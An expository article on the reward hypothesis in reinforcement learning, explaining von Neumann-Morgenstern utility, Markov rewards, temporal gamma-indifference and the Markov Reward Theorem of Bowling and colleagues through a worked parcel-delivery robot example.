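# When a goal can be written as a reward: representation theorems for the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning

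## The reward hypothesis and the idea of a representation theorem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. According to the reward hypothesis, this one signal is enough to represent any goal, from winning at chess to keeping a building warm. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, wrote on a web page in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number. Sutton credits the suggestion to Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, and Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) name the hypothesis after both men in the research post *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

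*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) pairs the hypothesis with John McCarthy's 1998 definition of intelligence: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." If McCarthy was right, and if having a goal always comes down to maximising expected reward, then solving reinforcement learning also solves the problem of building agents that achieve goals, which is why the hypothesis matters. The paper adds that the converse may hold too, since a machine that could achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward at least implicitly. Some reinforcement learning researchers are wary of how readily their colleagues accept the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

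*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim, that we can understand all the abilities of intelligence as serving the maximisation of reward. One could accept that every goal has a matching reward and still doubt that pursuing reward explains how an animal or a machine acquires its abilities.

### The basic concepts in one example

A simple example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A robot starts at a depot and must deliver a parcel to a customer's door. It can take the road, which leads to a street and then to the door, or a shortcut across a field. The shortcut leads straight to the door with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in a ditch, where the parcel is lost.

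Depot, street, door and ditch are states, the situations in which the agent can find itself. Taking the road, taking the shortcut, driving on, handing over and waiting are actions. A state together with the action that the agent takes there makes one transition, t for short, and a finite sequence of transitions is a history, h (many authors say trajectory). Three complete histories are possible here:

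- Fast: take the shortcut from the depot, hand over at the door.
- Slow: take the road from the depot, drive on from the street, hand over at the door.
- Lost: take the shortcut from the depot, wait in the ditch.

The empty history, ε, has no transitions, and t·h is the history h with the transition t placed before it. A policy is a rule that determines how the agent acts given its current state or, more generally, its whole history so far. In many problems the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, and not the state itself, so Bowling and colleagues define transitions using observations and actions. This distinction doesn't matter in the parcel example.

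So far the robot has an environment but no goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call such an environment a controlled Markov process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the probabilities that the interaction ends. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Adding a reward produces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. The distinction matters because the question is whether someone who already has a goal can express it as a reward.

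Suppose the robot's owner tries a reward of −1 for every stretch of driving, 10 for handing over the parcel and 0 for waiting in the ditch. This is a Markov reward: it depends only on the latest transition. To score a history one adds up its rewards, usually after multiplying each by a discount γ once for every transition that came before it, so that later rewards count for less. The total is the return. With γ = 0.9 the three histories score as follows:

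- Fast: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8
- Slow: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2
- Lost: −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1

The road always leads to Slow, so its expected return is 6.2. The shortcut's expected return is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−1) = 5.3, so a robot that maximises expected return takes the road. If the shortcut worked nine times in ten, its expected return would be 7.1 and the robot would cross the field. Sutton's wording doesn't mention a discount, but Bowling and colleagues read "cumulative sum" broadly enough to cover discounted, undiscounted and average reward.

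### The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

The owner in this example chose the numbers −1 and 10 arbitrarily. Real owners start from preferences about what happens. Ranking the three histories is not enough, because putting Fast above Slow and Slow above Lost doesn't determine whether the owner prefers a certain Slow to a 70% chance of Fast with a 30% chance of Lost, which is the only comparison that matters at the depot. The preferences therefore have to cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The shortcut is the lottery 0.7 Fast + 0.3 Lost. In the usual notation, A ≽ B means that the owner considers A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that the owner is indifferent between them.

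In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for a preference relation of this kind. In the form that Bowling and colleagues use, these vNM axioms are four:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The owner can compare a late parcel with any gamble on an early one, even if the answer is "I don't mind".
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An owner who likes Fast better than Slow and Slow better than Lost does not turn round and like Lost better than Fast.
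- Independence: for any lottery C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. If Fast is better than Slow, it remains the better plan when there is some chance that a strike will keep the robot at the depot whatever the plan was.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some gamble between Fast and Lost is exactly as good as a certain Slow.

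Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks, because it allows indifference between two options but not the lack of any view about how they compare. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers consider incomparable.

Independence is the axiom people have disputed most. According to Bowling and colleagues, many early readers found it implausible and so doubted von Neumann and Morgenstern's results. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it with the example of a coin that someone has already tossed but is still covering. If it landed heads, you get C whether you chose A or B. If it landed tails, you get the one you chose, so you should choose the better one. This argument is persuasive as long as the branch that did not come up has no bearing on how good the other branch is, which is not true of every goal. An owner who wants to keep the average number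 of lost parcels under some limit cares about all the branches together, so they may well reject the axiom.

### From break-even points to utilities

By the vNM theorem, a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to every lottery, with two properties:

- A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B);
- u(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

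The second property means that the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its histories, so one number per history is enough to rank every lottery.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to find the utilities. In the parcel example, their method gives the best history a utility of 1 and the worst 0, so u(Fast) = 1 and u(Lost) = 0. The owner then chooses between a certain Slow and a gamble between Fast and Lost, and we vary the chance of Fast until the owner is indifferent. If the owner takes the gamble at 0.9, refuses it at 0.7, and is indifferent at 0.8, then u(Slow) = 0.8.

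Those answers determine all the others. For example, a lottery might give a 0.3 chance of Fast, 0.5 of Slow and 0.2 of Lost. By independence, replacing Slow with its break-even gamble leaves the lottery exactly as good as before. The result is a gamble between Fast and Lost alone, in which the chance of Fast is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, the same as in the shortcut. The owner must therefore be indifferent between the original lottery and the shortcut, although nobody has asked the owner to compare them. Every comparison reduces in the same way to a comparison between two chances of Fast, and this is most of the proof.

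The converse is easier to prove. If expected utilities rank the lotteries, then completeness and transitivity hold because they hold for numbers. Independence holds because mixing A and B with the same C multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p, which is positive and so preserves the sign. Continuity holds because a weighted average of two numbers takes every value between them as the weight runs from 0 to 1.

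The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, because the theorem makes the utility unique only up to positive affine transformation. Any other function with the same two properties has the form a + b·u, where a is any number and b is positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. With a = −1 and b = 9, the utilities 1, 0.8 and 0 become 8, 6.2 and −1, which are the returns the robot's rewards produced earlier. So for an owner whose break-even point is 0.8, those rewards with that discount reproduce the preferences over all lotteries among the three histories. A more cautious owner, who would not give up a certain Slow for less than a 0.95 chance of Fast, needs different rewards.

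No such transformation changes the relative spacing of the outcomes. Slow lies 80% of the way from Lost to Fast on every admissible scale, but "Fast is worth 8" means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility number has meaning only insofar as it refers to a preference relation. Whether utility might still be something real inside the agent is a separate dispute.

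### What an "if and only if" theorem gives its reader

The vNM theorem is the model for a family of results called representation theorems, which show that a preference satisfies certain axioms if and only if some numerical function of a stated form reproduces it. The reward hypothesis requires a narrower form than vNM utility because a return accumulates step by step. A vNM utility assigns one number to each complete history, and the number for a long history need not be related to the numbers for its parts.

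Bowling and colleagues point out an easy way to close this gap, which is to define the reward for a transition t as the change in utility it brings, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is the history h followed by t. If the empty history has zero utility, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history, and the four vNM axioms are enough to make the hypothesis true. But such a reward depends on the entire history, so an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The interesting case is the Markov reward, for which Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. This axiom concerns how putting the same transition before both options affects the strength of a preference between them.

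Both directions of such a theorem are useful to someone who has a goal and wants a reward for it. If the goal satisfies the axioms, a reward exists and is worth looking for. If the goal violates one of them, no reward of that form can match it, so either the goal or the form has to change. A counterexample alone is less useful, because it shows that not all goals can be written as rewards, but someone with a particular goal still doesn't know whether theirs can.

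None of this settles whether the hypothesis is true. Despite their title, Bowling and colleagues say they neither affirm nor refute it and aim only to specify what it requires of a goal. They leave readers to judge whether those requirements are acceptable. Much also depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is one particular policy with a definite action for each state, because the reward can be 1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, the paper behind the 2021 post of the same name, let a goal be a set of acceptable policies and found that no Markov reward can express some of these sets. Both findings are correct, but they concern different mathematical claims, and Sutton's sentence is loose enough to fit either.

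This line of work began in economics in 1960, when Tjalling Koopmans proposed a condition called stationarity in "Stationary ordinal utility and impatience". Under stationarity, if two streams of outcomes begin the same way, changing their shared beginning does not affect which stream is better. In 2019 Silviu Pitis brought the axiomatic approach to reinforcement learning, adding several conditions to the vNM axioms and arguing that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference one might consider rational. Abel and colleagues published their counterexamples in 2021. A year later Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived a result equivalent to Pitis's from a single extra axiom, and in 2023 Bowling and colleagues extended the theory from Markov environments to arbitrary histories of observations and actions. In 2025 Ávila Pires and colleagues studied goals such as keeping a return within a given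 range. In 2026 Abel and Ho treated reward as a language whose expressions get their meaning from preferences, and they suspect that the conditions found so far are "just the tip of the iceberg".

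## Stating the goal as a preference, and choosing what it ranks

The owner of the parcel robot ranked lotteries over histories. They could instead have written down what the robot should do in every state, or listed the acceptable routes. Any of these might count as a goal, and whether a reward can express it depends on which one the owner has in mind.

Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants something done, and Bob, a learning agent who does whatever brings him the most reward. Alice must first decide what her task is, then separately look for a reward that conveys it to Bob. Asking how much rewards can express makes sense only once she has settled what form her tasks take.

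### One target policy

The simplest goal Alice could have is for Bob to follow one particular policy. If the interaction goes on forever, the Markov reward mentioned earlier, 1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other, makes that policy optimal. With a discount of 0.9, Bob collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 by following it, and no other behaviour can earn more. If the interaction can end, rewards of 0 and −1 are safer, because with 1 and −1 Bob might earn more by taking a wrong action that prolongs the interaction and then collecting 1 on each extra step. With 0 and −1, the target policy scores 0 and nothing can score higher.

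The construction works for any policy, sensible or not, so it makes the hypothesis trivial. But Alice has to know the right action in every state before she can write this reward, and Bob only has to copy her. Bowling and colleagues draw on McCarthy's definition of intelligence to object to defining goals as behaviour. If a goal is a behaviour, the only computation left for an intelligent agent is to carry out the policy or convert it to another form. Someone who wants a parcel delivered usually doesn't know the best way to do it, so they want a robot that can learn how.

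A single policy also leaves out most of what Alice cares about. Abel and colleagues use a small grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, with one goal square and one square on fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire and standing still forever count equally as failures, though Alice surely minds one more.

This matters in practice because training often stops short of the best policy. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward is then more likely to guide training well if it ranks all the policies correctly than if it only puts the right one on top. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a case where a reward may do only the latter. The agent's preferences satisfy seven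 axioms, and it has a best policy that depends only on the current state. For any fixed discount below 1, some reward makes this policy optimal and gives it exactly the right utility, but the same reward may rank the inferior policies in the wrong order.

### Sets and orderings of policies

Alice can divide the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which asks for less than one exact policy. Abel and colleagues score each policy by its expected return from the start state and consider two ways a reward might match her division. On the strict reading, the acceptable policies all have the same score and every unacceptable policy scores lower. On the lenient reading, the acceptable policies may have different scores, as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one.

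Abel and colleagues use a two-state example to prove that the choice of reading can determine whether a reward exists for a goal. In a version of their example, an agent passes through two rooms and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. Alice accepts every policy except pressing button 2 in both rooms. On the lenient reading, a reward of 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 2 expresses her goal, because the three acceptable policies have returns of 1 + γ, 1 and γ, while the unacceptable one has a return of 0.

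On the strict reading, no reward works. If "1 then 1" ties with "1 then 2", both buttons must give the same reward in the second room. If "1 then 1" also ties with "2 then 1", both must give the same reward in the first room. But then "2 then 2" ties with all the others, which the strict reading rules out.

Alice can also be more specific by ranking policies as great, tolerable or dreadful and leaving the rest unranked. A set of acceptable policies, on the strict reading, is the special case with two ranks. These orderings can be very long, since an environment with ten states and three actions already has 59,049 deterministic policies.

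Pitis raises a more basic difficulty. We may be unable to say which of two policies we prefer until we know where the agent is. Suppose an environment has two regions with no path between them. One policy may be better in the first region and worse in the second. Abel and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the start state.

### Orderings of what happens

Most owners care about policies only as a means to outcomes, so Abel and colleagues also let Alice order trajectories of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach some halfway point in under twenty. A reward expresses this ordering if ranking the trajectories by discounted return gives the same order.

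The choice at the depot showed that an ordering of single histories doesn't settle choices between gambles. Pitis adds that a trajectory records what happened but not what the agent risked. Fast looks like an excellent history, but when the robot set out, it had a 30% chance of ending up in the ditch. It is unclear whether the owner should judge this history by its outcome or by the quality of the decision. Judging the decision requires an assumption about how the robot would have behaved in the ditch, and the trajectory contains no information about that.

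Pitis therefore ranks what he calls prospects. A prospect is a state together with the policy the agent follows from then on, so none of the uncertainty has been resolved. This works only if the ranking doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state, which Pitis assumes separately. It is also awkward to ask anyone to compare prospects. The robot never has to choose between a prospect that begins at the depot and one that begins in the ditch, because it is only ever in one place. Pitis appeals to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing what position they will occupy, but concedes that there is no obvious way to elicit such preferences in practice.

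A lottery over histories can represent a gamble while still describing only what happens, and the vNM axioms govern preferences over such lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the histories from one given environment, which only determines which histories are possible. Bowling and colleagues don't fix an environment.

### The six assumptions of Bowling and colleagues

To test Sutton's sentence, Bowling and colleagues first give each of its phrases a mathematical reading. They number these readings as assumptions, and in plain words they are:

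1. A goal is a preference relation over lotteries of finite histories, and each history consists of the agent's own observations and actions.
2. In a given environment, one policy is at least as good as another if and only if, from some length onwards, the lottery over histories that it produces is always at least as good.
3. Maximising cumulative reward means that each transition has a reward and a discount between 0 and 1. One policy is at least as good as another if and only if, from some length onwards, its expected discounted sum is always at least as large.
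4. The reward hypothesis is true if every goal has a reward and a discount for which assumptions 2 and 3 order the policies in the same way.
5. If the goal belongs to a designer and not to the agent, it ranks lotteries over histories of the designer's observations. This replaces assumption 1.
6. In that case the designer computes each reward from those observations, applies the discount, and passes the agent the result. The agent's policies then compare by the plain sum of what it receives. This replaces assumption 3.

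Assumption 1 does not involve an environment. The owner first ranks histories, and the environment and the policy then determine which histories occur and how often. The agent therefore has to find out which policy leads to the preferred histories in its environment.

It also means that a reward, if one exists, works in every environment. Abel and colleagues study goals that are defined over the policies of a particular environment. Some of these goals can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but not by the same reward in all of them. In that setting, Alice has to know exactly which environment Bob will be in.

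Assumption 1 requires the owner to rank histories that could never happen. Pitis thinks this is too much to ask, and gives the example of a chess game that consists of the move e4 over and over. It is hard to see what it would mean to prefer that game to another.

Assumptions 1 and 5 distinguish what Bowling and colleagues call subjective and objective goals. An objective goal is one that belongs to someone other than the agent; it need not be impartial. Suppose the robot's owner wants the parcel to arrive dry, but the robot can't detect water. A wet delivery and a dry one may then give the robot the same history, so no reward computed from its observations can distinguish them. An owner who hears from the customer can still reward only the dry delivery.

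Under assumption 6, the robot receives rewards with the discount already applied. With a discount of 0.9, it receives the 10 points for handing over the parcel as 9 on the fast route and 8.1 on the slow one. Bowling and colleagues chose this to keep the usual interface, in which the agent gets one number at each step, but they note that the designer could send the reward and the discount separately.

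### Comparing policies that run forever

Keeping a building warm is a task with no end, but assumption 1 covers only finite histories. Assumption 2 covers such tasks by comparing policies over the long run. The preferred policy may keep changing for any length of time, provided that it eventually stops changing. Abel and Ho call this a natural view but only one choice among others.

Sometimes the comparison never settles. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, describes a task without discounting in which one choice leads to the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another leads to c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, where c is a number between 0 and 2. If c is 1, the running totals after each of the first five steps are:

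- First choice: 2, 2, 4, 4, 6
- Second choice: 1, 3, 3, 5, 5

The first choice is ahead after every odd step and the second after every even step, so neither stays ahead from some step on, and assumption 2 doesn't rank them. This can happen even though the completeness axiom holds for all lotteries over finite histories. The goal and the reward still match, since both leave the same pair of policies unranked, but an agent in this position has no best policy.

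One could compare average reward per step instead. Both choices average 1, so they tie even if c is a million, because the rewards in any finite number of steps don't affect the long-run average. A finer method averages the first choice's lead in total reward over time. The lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its average is 1 − c, and the first choice is better exactly when c is below 1.

Other authors have used axioms to handle infinite time. *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Sobel, 1975) studies endless decision processes in which the decision maker has a preference order but no numerical rewards. It assumes countable transitivity, which extends transitivity from finite chains of comparisons to endless ones. Roughly, if following a policy for one more step never makes things worse, then following it forever doesn't either.

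Pitis uses a comparable axiom about utilities, called horizon continuity. If an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility of this plan must approach the utility of never switching as n grows, so the distant future has to matter less and less. An owner who cares only about the long-run average violates this axiom, because a robot that switches after a million steps still ends up with the second policy's average. Assumption 2 allows such an owner, because Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a strictly higher average reward eventually gets ahead in total reward and stays ahead.

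In a third approach, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless history as the limit of the utilities of its longer and longer beginnings. If there is no limit, this definition may not allow the policies to be compared. If rewards are bounded and the discount is fixed below 1, the choice between these approaches hardly matters, because the totals converge and the policy with the higher limit ranks higher under all of them.

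### A state the agent never reaches

One of the counterexamples in Abel and colleagues depends entirely on what the goal ranks. It has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent starts in s₀ and never reaches s₁ as long as it takes a₂. Alice accepts only the policy π₂₁, which takes a₂ in s₀ and would take a₁ in s₁. She rejects π₂₂, which takes a₂ in both. An agent has the same experiences under either policy, so it collects the same reward whatever the reward function is, and no reward function can rank π₂₁ above π₂₂. Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type of counterexample.

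This is consistent with the earlier construction, which supplies a reward for any single policy. That construction makes π₂₁ optimal, with a score of 10 at a discount of 0.9, but π₂₂ also scores 10, and Abel and colleagues require π₂₁ to beat every other policy. If one run in ten began in s₁, π₂₁ would still score 10, while π₂₂ would lose at least 2 points on those runs and average at most 9.8. However, a random starting point is equivalent to a new first state from which the agent can reach s₁, so this solution changes the environment.

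Bowling and colleagues don't accept Alice's preference as a goal. The two policies produce identical lotteries over histories at every length, and nobody can prefer a lottery to itself, so the policies are equally good under assumption 2. Pitis excludes the same preference with an axiom called the irrelevance of unrealizable actions, under which an agent is indifferent between two policies that generate the same process from its current state.

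Alice's view still has some merit. A parcel robot that always takes the road never enters the ditch. One version of its policy would wait if the robot ever ended up there, and another would spin the wheels until the motor burned out. The owner has good reason to prefer the version that waits, because a lorry might knock the robot off the road or the map might be wrong.

But an owner who worries about this thinks the robot could end up in the ditch, and can correct the model of the environment by giving that event a small probability. The two policies then produce different lotteries. The goal doesn't need to change, because under assumption 1 the owner has already ranked histories in which the robot waits in a ditch against histories in which it burns out its motor.

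It is harder to accommodate an owner who is certain that the robot will never leave the road and still objects to the policy that would burn out the motor. This owner's goal is about the policy itself, much as people think less of someone who would steal given the chance, even if the chance never comes. Subramani and colleagues distinguish ways of specifying an objective that order policies directly from ways that order lotteries over trajectories, and only a direct ordering can capture this goal. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals concern what happens, so they haven't shown that this owner is confused. But no reward that depends on the agent's experience, even on its whole history, can express the owner's preference, because the two policies never lead to different experiences.

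## Checking the preference against the Markov Reward Theorem

Recall that the four vNM axioms alone are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. For a transition t that follows a history h, Bowling and colleagues define it as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Over a history of three transitions, the agent receives:

- for t₁: u(t₁) − u(ε)
- for t₂: u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)
- for t₃: u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)

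When we add these rewards, u(t₁) and u(t₁·t₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(ε). The same cancellation happens for histories of any length. With u(ε) = 0, the undiscounted sum of the rewards equals the utility of the history.

In the parcel example, the dependence on h means that the reward for handing over the parcel depends on how the robot reached the door. We use the example's returns as utilities, including those of unfinished histories. On the shortcut, the handover raises the utility from −1 to 8, so its reward is 9. On the road, it raises the utility from −1.9 to 6.2, so its reward is 8.1.

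Here the two figures follow a simple rule, since each is the fixed reward of 10 after discounting. The vNM axioms don't guarantee such a rule. In an example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an agent can reach a junction by two routes, say by the hill or by the river. The axioms allow it to prefer the left exit after the hill and the right exit after the river. With ten possible transitions, there are a million histories of length six, and each could need its own entry in the table of rewards. A Markov reward needs only ten entries, plus a discount for each transition if the discount varies.

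### Expressing strength of preference through lotteries

A Markov reward exists only if the utilities of longer histories depend in a regular way on those of shorter ones. To state this as a condition on preferences, we need to express how strongly the owner prefers one thing to another without mentioning utility, which we can do with lotteries.

Suppose the owner prefers A to B by α times as much as C to D, where α is a positive number. In terms of utility,

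u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D))

and so

u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C)

Now divide both sides by 1 + α. If we write q for 1/(1 + α), then α/(1 + α) is 1 − q, and the coefficients have become probabilities:

q·u(A) + (1 − q)·u(D) = q·u(B) + (1 − q)·u(C)

Each side is the expected utility of a lottery, so the owner is indifferent between the two lotteries:

qA + (1 − q)D ~ qB + (1 − q)C

The last line contains only a preference and some probabilities. The parcel robot's owner has already made a comparison of this kind, judging a guaranteed Slow exactly as good as a 0.8 chance of Fast and a 0.2 chance of Lost. This is the formula with A = Fast, B = C = Slow, D = Lost, and α = 1/4. So the owner's preference for Fast over Slow is a quarter as strong as the preference for Slow over Lost.

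Temporal γ-indifference uses the same method to describe what a shared beginning does to a preference. For each transition t there is a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ~ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A, where q = 1/(1 + γ(t))

Here t·A is the lottery A with t placed before each of its histories. The formula means that the owner's preference for t·A over t·B is γ(t) times as strong as their preference for A over B.

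To check it with numbers, let u(A) = 10 and u(B) = 4, and let t have a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5. Then u(t·A) = 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and u(t·B) = 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Since q is 2/3, the two lotteries have these values:

- Left: 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4 = 16/3
- Right: 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10 = 16/3

The lead of A over B was 6, and putting t in front has halved it to 3.

A single pair of lotteries is a weak test, because we can often choose γ(t) to fit it. If the owner had valued t·A at 7, the lead would have shrunk from 6 to 4, and γ(t) = 2/3 would have fitted. But the same γ(t) has to work for every pair. A's lead over the empty history, whose utility is 0, would be 10 before t and 7 − 1 = 6 after it. That requires γ(t) = 0.6, so the owner would violate the axiom.

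If γ(t) = 1, the axiom reduces to ½(t·A) + ½B ~ ½(t·B) + ½A, so when a fair coin decides between A and B, the owner doesn't mind which of them has t in front of it. If γ(t) = 0, the axiom reduces to t·A ~ t·B, so nothing that happens after t matters to the owner.

### The theorem and its proof

The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that a preference relation over lotteries of finite histories satisfies the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r and a discount γ, with γ(t) between 0 and 1, such that:

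- A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B);
- the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its histories;
- u(ε) = 0, and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every transition t and history h.

The discount in the last line is the same γ that appears in the axiom. Applying that line repeatedly gives, for three transitions,

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

With a constant discount this is the ordinary return.

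The proof from the axioms to the reward takes five steps:

1. The vNM axioms give a utility u. Shift it so that u(ε) = 0.
2. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
3. Apply temporal γ-indifference with a single history h for A and the empty history for B. Since t·ε is just t, this gives q(t·h) + (1 − q)ε ~ qt + (1 − q)h.
4. Lotteries between which the owner is indifferent have equal expected utility, so q·u(t·h) + (1 − q)·u(ε) = q·u(t) + (1 − q)·u(h).
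5. Divide by q. Since (1 − q)/q = γ(t) and u(ε) = 0, what remains is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For the other direction, suppose that u, r and γ are as the theorem describes. The vNM axioms hold because u ranks lotteries by expected utility. Averaging the recursive formula over the histories in a lottery A gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), or

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on A, so the left-hand side has the same value for any other lottery B:

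u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B)

Moving the negative terms to the opposite sides gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). After dividing by 1 + γ(t), the two sides are the expected utilities of the two lotteries in the axiom, so the owner is indifferent between them.

To check a goal against the axiom, it is enough to check the case where B is the empty history, for every transition and every history. The first half of the proof uses only this case to derive the recursive formula, and the formula implies the rest of the axiom.

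The formula predates its use in reinforcement learning. Pitis notes that Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 derived similar formulas, in a literature concerned mainly with streams of income or consumption.

### What the theorem determines

Setting u(ε) = 0 fixes a at 0 in the vNM transformation a + b·u. Changing b multiplies every reward by the same positive number but doesn't change the discount, because γ(t) is a ratio of two differences in utility. The reward is therefore unique up to positive scale, and the discount is unique. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention one exception for the discount. If the owner considers everything that could follow t exactly as good as stopping, γ(t) can take any value, because there is no strength of preference for it to multiply.

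This uniqueness depends on the owner comparing histories of different lengths, including the empty history, ε. (Bowling and colleagues' printed definition of the set of finite histories starts at length one, but their theorem and proof both need ε.) Suppose we add 5 to the reward for setting out from the depot, whichever route the robot takes. The returns of Fast, Slow and Lost rise from 8, 6.2 and −1 to 13, 11.2 and 4, and the owner's choices among the three stay the same. But the empty history still has a utility of 0, so losing the parcel now ranks above doing nothing, when it used to rank below.

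Adding 1 to every reward distorts the preference more. Slow has one more transition than the other two histories, so the returns become 9.9, 8.91 and 0.9, and the break-even chance between Fast and Lost rises from 0.8 to 0.89. So under the theorem, the zero point of the reward has a meaning. A positive r(t) means the owner would rather have t happen, with nothing after it, than have nothing happen.

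The comparisons across lengths also make the theorem stricter than the reward hypothesis needs, at least as interpreted by Bowling and colleagues, who compare policies only by lotteries over histories of equal length. The direction from axioms to reward matters most to someone looking for a reward. If the five axioms hold, each policy's expected return after n steps is the utility of its n-step lottery, so the reward ranks policies exactly as the goal does.

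The converse, that a preference must satisfy all five axioms if a reward can express it, is correct for lotteries over histories of all lengths but not for policies. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds if and only if the preference satisfies the axioms, and Abel and Ho, in an informal restatement, present the theorem as a result about preferences over policies. Suppose an owner cares only about how long a history is, and gives a history of n transitions the utility n². The recursive formula would need γ(t) = 3 when h has one transition, since 4 = 1 + 3 × 1, and γ(t) = 2 when h has two, since 9 = 1 + 2 × 4, so the preference violates temporal γ-indifference. Yet all histories of the same length are equally good, so all policies tie, and a reward of 0 for everything reproduces the tie. An owner whose preference fails the axiom only in comparisons across lengths may therefore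 still find a reward that ranks every policy correctly.

### Delivering exactly one parcel

Suppose a customer has ordered one parcel from a depot that holds a large stock of identical ones. The owner wants the robot to deliver exactly one. At each step the robot either delivers or waits, and because the customer takes each parcel indoors, the robot's observations don't show whether it has already made a delivery. A history has utility 1 if it contains exactly one delivery and 0 otherwise. The owner ranks lotteries by expected utility, so the owner's preference satisfies all four vNM axioms.

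The value of the next step depends on the past:

| What has happened so far | Utility if the robot now waits | Utility if the robot now delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| One delivery | 1 | 0 |

One delivery beats none, but once the robot has made a delivery, another is worse than none. To see how this violates the axiom, write d for delivering and w for waiting, and put d in place of both t and A, and w in place of B:

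q(d·d) + (1 − q)w ~ q(d·w) + (1 − q)d

Every history on the left has two deliveries or none, so the left side is certain to fail. Every history on the right has exactly one delivery and succeeds, so the owner can't be indifferent between the two sides for any value of q. γ(d) would have to be −1 for the recursive formula to turn a preference for delivering into an equally strong preference for waiting.

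Trying out rewards leads to the same result. With a constant positive discount, the robot keeps delivering forever if delivering earns more than waiting, and never delivers if it earns less. The most promising attempt is to give a delivery a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, so that nothing after it counts. The first delivery then raises the score, but a second doesn't lower it, since d·w and d·d both score 1.

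Unlike the preference of the owner who cared about n², this owner's preference fails in comparisons between histories of equal length, and a longer task doesn't help. The plan "deliver once and then wait" is better than "only wait" if the robot has begun by waiting, but worse if it has begun by delivering. A Markov reward multiplies the difference in value between the plans by γ(w) in the first case and γ(d) in the second. Neither factor is negative, so the difference can't change sign. The robot needs a record of whether it has already delivered.

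One of the counterexamples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* has the same structure. In terms of the two rooms with two buttons, Alice accepts only the policies that press different buttons in the two rooms. Bowling and colleagues call this the entailment type, because whether an action is desirable depends on what the agent does elsewhere, and they trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference. Under that axiom, the first press can scale Alice's preference between the second room's buttons, but it can't reverse that preference or create one. If she favours one button when considering the second room by itself, pressing the same button in the first room reverses her preference. If she is indifferent, either first press creates a preference.

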